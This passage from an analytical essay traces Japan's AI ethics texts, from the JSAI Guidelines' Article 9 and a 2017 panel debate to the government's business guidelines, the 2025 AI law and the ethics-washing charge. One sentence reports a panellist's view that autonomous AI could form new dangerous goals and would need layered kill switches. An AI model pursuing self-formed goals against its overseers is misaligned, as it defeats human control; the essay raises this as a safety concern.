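At the open discussion in May 2017, Matsuo accepted that the article did not describe any existing technology. If researchers ever built such AI, it would have to follow the guidelines, and so would any AI it built. He again appealed to Japanese culture, this time also citing the myriad gods of Shinto and the country's large number of industrial robots per person.

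Nishida, who had pushed for the article, gave a more practical reason. AI was beginning to make decisions that affect people's lives and property, as in self-driving cars and financial trading, and society needed to prevent it from doing harm. But people had developed their laws and social rules for dealing with each other, so Nishida saw some point in giving AI a social position, or a legal one like a corporation's. In JSAI's English summary of the event, a panellist, presumably Nishida, says that AI needed to be recognised as a legal person, which is stronger than Nishida's reported words in Japanese.

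Danit Gal liked the idea of holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, and called it revolutionary. But she wondered how people could build AI in the image of human intelligence, which they did not fully understand, and whether society should treat AI as an equal, a servant or a superior. Her main objection was that the article might create a double standard, because people would expect AI to behave like a human when they themselves had made the data and algorithms behind its decisions.

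Hori replied that the committee was not claiming that AI was equal, superior or inferior to people, and that society as a whole should decide that. He read Article 9 as a question about what people would need to consider if somebody created AI that could be a member of society. He then asked Gal what she meant by a double standard. She answered that people expected machines to have reason, morals and human-like responsibility, but no machine could yet bear responsibility. She added that if the guidelines were to treat AI as a member of society, they would have to give it duties and responsibilities too, and that the committee did not seem to have thought about this.

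Hori's reply deals with the status of AI but does not fully answer Gal. Several of JSAI's articles set out responsibilities, such as warning the public of danger. It is hard to see how a machine could observe them "in the same manner as the members of the JSAI" if nobody could hold it responsible for failing to. Takashi Hase, a science fiction writer on the committee, partly conceded this later in the discussion, saying that AI that could not communicate or account for itself would struggle to become a member of society. He also thought the committee might have to rewrite the article if AI became more ethical than people.

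Yamakawa made the most technical argument about the subject of Article 9. He said that highly autonomous AI could develop new goals by interacting with the world, even if humans had designed its original goals. Engineers would need kill switches at several levels, and ways to detect dangerous goals and prevent them from forming. This again raised the article's problem of how to give AI a humanlike sense of ethics.

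The panel disagreed about whether to call AI a tool. Satoshi Kurihara of the University of Electro-Communications said that it was currently a tool, and that the difficulties would begin when it started to find its own purposes. Nishida thought it dangerous to call AI a tool even now. He expected it to become more like a partner in the long run, and predicted that people working with autonomous AI would behave more ethically than people using AI as a tool. Gal asked whether such a partner would be free to express itself and make decisions. Nishida would grant it freedom of expression, but was unsure who should make the final decision.

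The Principles Council took Kurihara's view. It described AI as "a technologically advanced tool" and wanted a society in which people use AI to live richer lives. It gave responsibility for the consequences to the people and organisations involved, and did not discuss whether AI could bear any. The council had chosen to treat AI as complex information systems in general, so it had little reason to consider AI as a possible member of society.

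Three of the council's members, Matsuo, Hori and Ema, had helped to prepare JSAI's text. The Ethics Committee's slides of June 2016 list them among its nine members. Yet the Social Principles do not include Article 9. The three may not have tried to add it, since Matsuo and Hori had both defended the article as a way to raise questions, and a government statement of principles is a poor place to raise them.

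### Whether the shared wording shows borrowing

JSAI shares nine values with both government texts, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because the ministry also found all nine in the EU and OECD documents. Those documents are imperfect comparisons because their final versions came out after the Social Principles. Japan had also been promoting its own ideas to the G7 since 2016, so some of the influence may have run from Japan to the OECD. The OECD's older guidelines on privacy and digital security, which the ministry listed as references, are a better comparison. They were last revised in 2013 and 2015, before any of the Japanese texts, and anyone writing about those subjects could have drawn on them.

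Close resemblances also occur where borrowing is doubtful. In the Japanese version of Article 1, JSAI's members protect human rights and dignity and respect cultural diversity. The nearest match in the table is one of the Asilomar principles, on "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". The Future of Life Institute published it in January 2017, a month after the Ethics Committee finished its revised version. The committee could have borrowed the phrase when it made some later changes, but both groups could just as well have taken it from the ordinary language of human rights. JSAI also wanted to learn from the public, which Gal thought unusual, but the Partnership on AI had promised in September 2016 to "educate and listen to the public".

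Shared ideas that were more unusual would be better evidence of influence. JSAI had at least three: the duty to warn society, the protection of people who report misuse, and Article 9. None of them appears in the Social Principles or in the ministry's summary of the 2017 R&D draft. The council's list of grounds for discrimination resembles the one that JSAI dropped from its 2016 draft, but such lists are standard in anti-discrimination law.

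The principles in the 2017 R&D draft are also unlikely to have come from JSAI. Eight of them predate JSAI's first draft, and the ninth, on collaboration, has no counterpart in JSAI's text.

If there was any borrowing, the society most likely took the idea of controllability in Article 5 from the ministry. The Ethics Committee added the article after June 2016, when the ministry had already proposed controllability as a principle, and Matsuo and Ema had sat on the panel behind that proposal. The article uses the same Japanese term for controllability, *seigyo kanōsei*, as the 2017 R&D draft. But this is an ordinary technical term, and a committee of AI researchers could easily have chosen it without the ministry's influence.

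## From voluntary principles to Japan's AI law

After 2019 the government reused the Social Principles and much of the 2017 R&D draft in guidelines for business. Japan's parliament passed an AI law in 2025, but the principles stayed voluntary. Officials did not name the JSAI Guidelines when they explained where the later texts came from, though several people who had served on JSAI's Ethics Committee continued to advise the communications ministry.

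### The 2022 review

By 2022 the Network Society Conference had guidelines for developing AI (the 2017 R&D draft) and for using it (the 2019 AI Utilization Guidelines). Governments and companies had issued many more since then, and in April 2021 the European Commission had proposed binding rules. The Conference's *報告書2022* (2022) compared its two texts with 67 foreign and 22 Japanese guidelines. It also examined what companies were doing and cases where AI had gone wrong, such as biased hiring software and fatal crashes of self-driving cars.

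The panel found 22 values in these documents, 16 of which were already in the ministry's 2019 comparison table. The new ones included robustness, traceability, and monitoring and audit. One member thought these mattered because they concern systems in operation.

After several years of work on principles, the panel concluded that its existing ones covered most of the cases where something had gone wrong, and that the difficulty was putting them into practice. It then discussed checklists, certification schemes and merging the two sets of guidelines, and repeated that any revision should not hold back innovation or overburden developers and users.

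One member argued that the 2017 R&D draft had largely served its historical role. The ministry had written it to start an international discussion, and the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO now had shared frameworks of their own. The member wanted a new title, structure and content. The panel agreed that any revised guidelines should give concrete form to the Social Principles.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

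In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a government expert body, called for "guardrails" against the risks of AI. The communications and economy ministries responded by merging the 2017 R&D draft, the AI Utilization Guidelines and the economy ministry's 2022 governance guidelines. According to their *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), the ministries took public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024 and published version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April.

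The new guidelines are for companies and other organisations that develop AI, provide it or use it in their work. The ministries left out data providers and people who use AI outside work, although the 2019 guidelines had covered both.

The main text has ten common guidelines. In *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, Yusuke Iino (2024) explained on behalf of the economy ministry that the ministries had based them on the Social Principles and added points from foreign discussions and the risks of newer technology. The ministries also kept the three basic values of the Social Principles: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The table compares the ten headings with the earlier texts.

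| Common guideline (2024) | Nearest part of the Social Principles | Nearest part of the 2017 R&D draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | Human-centric | Ethics; user assistance |
| Safety | Security | Safety |
| Fairness | Fairness, accountability and transparency | Ethics (comment on biased data) |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy |
| Security | Security | Security |
| Transparency | Fairness, accountability and transparency | Transparency |
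| Accountability | Fairness, accountability and transparency | Accountability |
| Education and literacy | Education and literacy | None |
| Fair competition | Fair competition | Basic philosophy only |
| Innovation | Innovation | Collaboration; basic philosophy |

All seven Social Principles remain. The ministries split the combined principle on fairness, accountability and transparency into three and gave safety its own heading, as it had in 2017. Less of the R&D draft remains. Its first principle, collaboration between AI systems, is now a point about interoperability under innovation. Controllability no longer has a heading, and the advice to have people step in at suitable moments is under fairness.

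Iino listed ten sources for the common guidelines. Four were Japanese government texts, including the Social Principles and the 2017 R&D draft, and the others came from the EU, the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the United States. The JSAI Guidelines were not among them, but this is only weak evidence that the ministries overlooked JSAI, because the list included no texts by companies or learned societies.

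They did use one such text in the annex, which gives examples of good practice. In one example, an imaginary company bases its internal rules on the generative AI guidelines of the Japan Deep Learning Association, which Matsuo represented on the Principles Council. These guidelines were probably more useful for the purpose because a company can apply them directly to its staff, whereas JSAI had written for individual researchers.

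For businesses that handle the most advanced AI, the ministries added 12 points from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched under Japan's presidency in 2023. One is that developers should share information responsibly and report incidents. That point is closer to JSAI's duty to warn society than anything in the government's earlier principles, but the ministries took it from the G7.

The ministries published version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, the date on the overview of its annex, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）概要* (2026). They explained the latest update by pointing to the spread of AI agents and "physical AI", such as robots. Members of the expert panels had asked for a text that described specific risks and countermeasures but that small firms and local governments could still manage.

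### The 2025 law

Parliament passed the AI law on 28 May 2025. It took partial effect on 4 June and full effect on 1 September. Japanese Law Translation's English version is titled *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). The law has 28 articles and no penalties, and it doesn't mention the Social Principles or JSAI.

The law mainly aims to promote AI. It covers technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement. The Principles Council had chosen a much looser definition to close loopholes, but loopholes matter less in a law with no penalties.

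The duties vary by group:

- **Businesses** that develop, provide or use AI are to endeavour to use it actively, and "must cooperate" with national and local government measures.
- **Universities and other research institutes** are to endeavour to carry out research, spread the results, train people and cooperate with the government.
- **Citizens** are to endeavour to learn about AI and to cooperate.
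- **The national government** has to draw up a basic plan, issue guidelines in line with international norms, and study cases where AI has infringed people's rights. It then gives guidance and advice based on what it finds.

Research institutes therefore have a weaker duty to cooperate than businesses do. When the national or local government makes policy that involves universities, it must also respect researchers' independence.

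The law also lists dangers, including crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and calls for transparency in research and use, but it does not specify what anyone has to disclose. It does not require developers to warn the public of dangers, as JSAI's members must, or protect people who report misuse. It also has no equivalent of JSAI's Article 9, since it assigns all responsibilities to people and institutions.

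A new headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, is in charge of the policy. On 19 December 2025 it adopted the guidance that Article 13 requires, and the cabinet approved the first basic plan four days later, according to the communications ministry's slides of March 2026.

The guidance is also voluntary. The government's summary of the draft describes it as a way to encourage everyone involved with AI to act on their own initiative. Its ten elements match the ten common guidelines for business, apart from small changes of wording. The guidance, which the law requires, therefore covers all the subjects of the Social Principles, even though the law does not mention them by name.

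In the summary, the government asks both businesses and research institutes to set up AI governance, be transparent, use technical means to ensure safety and consider the interests of people who hold data. In 2017 the communications ministry refused to write a separate guideline for researchers, and the government has kept to that approach.

Ministries pass the guidance on through organisations in their fields. On 3 March 2026, for example, the health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to tell its members about the guidance. The Social Principles also remain in official use. *AIセーフティ ファクトシート 2025* (2026), by Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists them first among the country's AI principles and strategies.

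The cabinet adopted a second basic plan on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), subtitled "Japan AI Transformation; A Stronger Nation. Greater Prosperity.", lists governance third among its four groups of measures, after the use and development of AI. According to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026), the government wants to spread AI agents faster without depending on particular suppliers or countries, and to make AI more reliable.

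### JSAI and its members since 2019

For the 2022 review, the ministry included a JSAI statement on machine learning and fairness among the 22 Japanese documents in its slides for the panel, *AI開発ガイドライン及びAI利活用ガイドラインに関するレビュー②* (2022). The JSAI Guidelines were not on the list. The ministry may have wanted newer material, since it had already covered the guidelines in its 2019 table and most of the other documents were company policies from 2019 or later.

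In the passage the ministry quoted, JSAI argued that machine learning predicts the future from past examples, so a biased past tends to produce biased predictions. People who want a future different from the past therefore have to intervene carefully to keep the predictions fair. The passage goes further than the JSAI Guidelines, which do not cover how discrimination gets into a system.

JSAI also described machine learning as merely a tool and said that people decide how to use it. This statement is compatible with Article 9 of the guidelines, though the two seem to conflict, because it concerns existing machine learning, whereas Article 9 concerns AI that nobody has built. Toyoaki Nishida had objected to the word "tool" in 2017, but the society was now using much the same language as the Principles Council to describe present technology.

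Individual members remained closer to the government than the society did. At least five of the Ethics Committee's 2016 and 2017 members later sat on the communications ministry's panels. The ministry's AI Governance Study Group now does most of the work on the business guidelines, and the Network Society Conference approves the important decisions.

| Ethics Committee member, 2016–17 | Ministry panels, July 2022 | Ministry panels, March 2026 | Affiliation on the 2026 list |
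|---|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Matsuo | Conference | Conference | University of Tokyo |
| Arisa Ema | Study group | Study group | Tokyo College, University of Tokyo |
| Toyoaki Nishida | Both | Study group | University of Fukuchiyama |
| Hideaki Takeda | Study group | Study group | National Institute of Informatics |
| Koichi Hori | Both | Neither | – |

The ministry listed Matsuo as a professor of engineering and Ema as an associate professor. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a panellist at JSAI's 2017 discussion, was on both panels in 2026 as head of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative. Nobody on the panels represented JSAI, although other organisations had representatives, including the business federation Keidanren, a housewives' federation and an AI governance association. These lists do not cover the Cabinet Office's advisory bodies, so they give only a minimum number of people from JSAI who have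 advised the government since 2023.

The four remaining members held one of the conference's 25 seats and three of the study group's 32. The ministry's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026) lists Ema and Takeda, but not Matsuo or Nishida, as attending the joint meeting of 12 March 2026 that discussed the release of version 1.2.

### The charge of ethics-washing

In 2023 Wright raised the charge that Japanese AI ethics amounts to "ethics-washing", meaning that the principles make AI look respectable without changing what people do. Much of the evidence in his article concerns how the texts came about. For example, the 2017 panel insisted that it was not preparing regulation, and its divided members settled on abstract wording. Other examples are the rebranding behind Society 5.0 and the omission of sexism from the JSAI Guidelines. JSAI's lack of compliance checks also supports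 the charge.

This evidence shows that the documents were not meant to bind anyone. It is less useful for judging whether companies and researchers changed their behaviour. The government was also open about the legal status of its principles, so if they gave a false impression, it was not that they were binding rules.

In its summary of the AI law, the Cabinet Office says that Japan is behind in developing and using AI and that many of its people are anxious about the technology. The government bases its case for soft law partly on these concerns. It wants to encourage innovation and also manage the risks, for which it relies partly on the criminal code and industry-specific laws. Relying on existing law is reasonable for harms that are already illegal, such as fraud or leaks of personal data, but less convincing for harms that no existing law covers.

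Officials also argue that guidance can keep up with the technology. The record supports this, because the ministries published three versions of the business guidelines in two years and addressed AI agents in the third.

A communications ministry survey of companies in five industry associations, conducted in October and November 2025, gives some evidence on whether businesses follow the guidelines. According to the ministry's slides, 81% of respondents said their department knew of the guidelines, up from 79% a year earlier, and 46% had used them in their work on AI governance, also an increase. Respondents mostly used them to write or update internal rules, to share as a reference within the organisation, and to work out which risks mattered most.

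These figures count against the strongest version of the charge, that the principles change nothing. But the associations included some devoted to deep learning and AI governance, whose members probably know more about the subject than most firms, and even there more than half had not used the guidelines. The companies were also reporting on their own internal rules, and the survey did not test whether those rules changed how they build or use AI.

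Some of the comments the ministry collected from companies and panel members were close to the critics' view. One commenter pointed out that nothing compels businesses to comply, and suggested that those that do should get some benefit. Others found the guidelines too long, too abstract or hard to search. The ministry proposed a chatbot, explanatory videos and an award for best practice. In 2022 somebody had suggested stronger incentives, either tax breaks or preference in public procurement, but the panel thought these needed careful consideration.

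The law changes little for businesses. One Asia Lawyers, a group of law firms, concluded in an August 2026 newsletter that Article 7 was in effect the only provision addressed to companies. It requires them to cooperate with government measures, but the law does not define cooperation or penalise companies that refuse. The headquarters may ask private parties for help when it particularly needs it, but has no stated power to compel them. The 2017 panel's assurance that its principles were not a step towards regulation has so far proved largely correct.

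The firm nevertheless warned clients not to conclude that no action was needed, because the guidance and the business guidelines fill the gaps in the law and set the standard of conduct in practice. This seems right as advice for a cautious company, but it does not answer the critics, who are more concerned about companies that are not cautious.

The larger change is that the government now has a legal responsibility to study cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and to advise those involved based on what it learns. Before 2025, it could publish principles and do nothing more. If it studies these cases thoroughly and publishes the results, there will be much better evidence on whether voluntary principles work.

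The government could also make the rules stricter. The law requires it to review how the law is working in light of social, economic and international changes, and to act if necessary, but sets no deadline. According to One Asia Lawyers, the government goes further in its second basic plan and promises to review the whole system actively and constantly, including the law itself.
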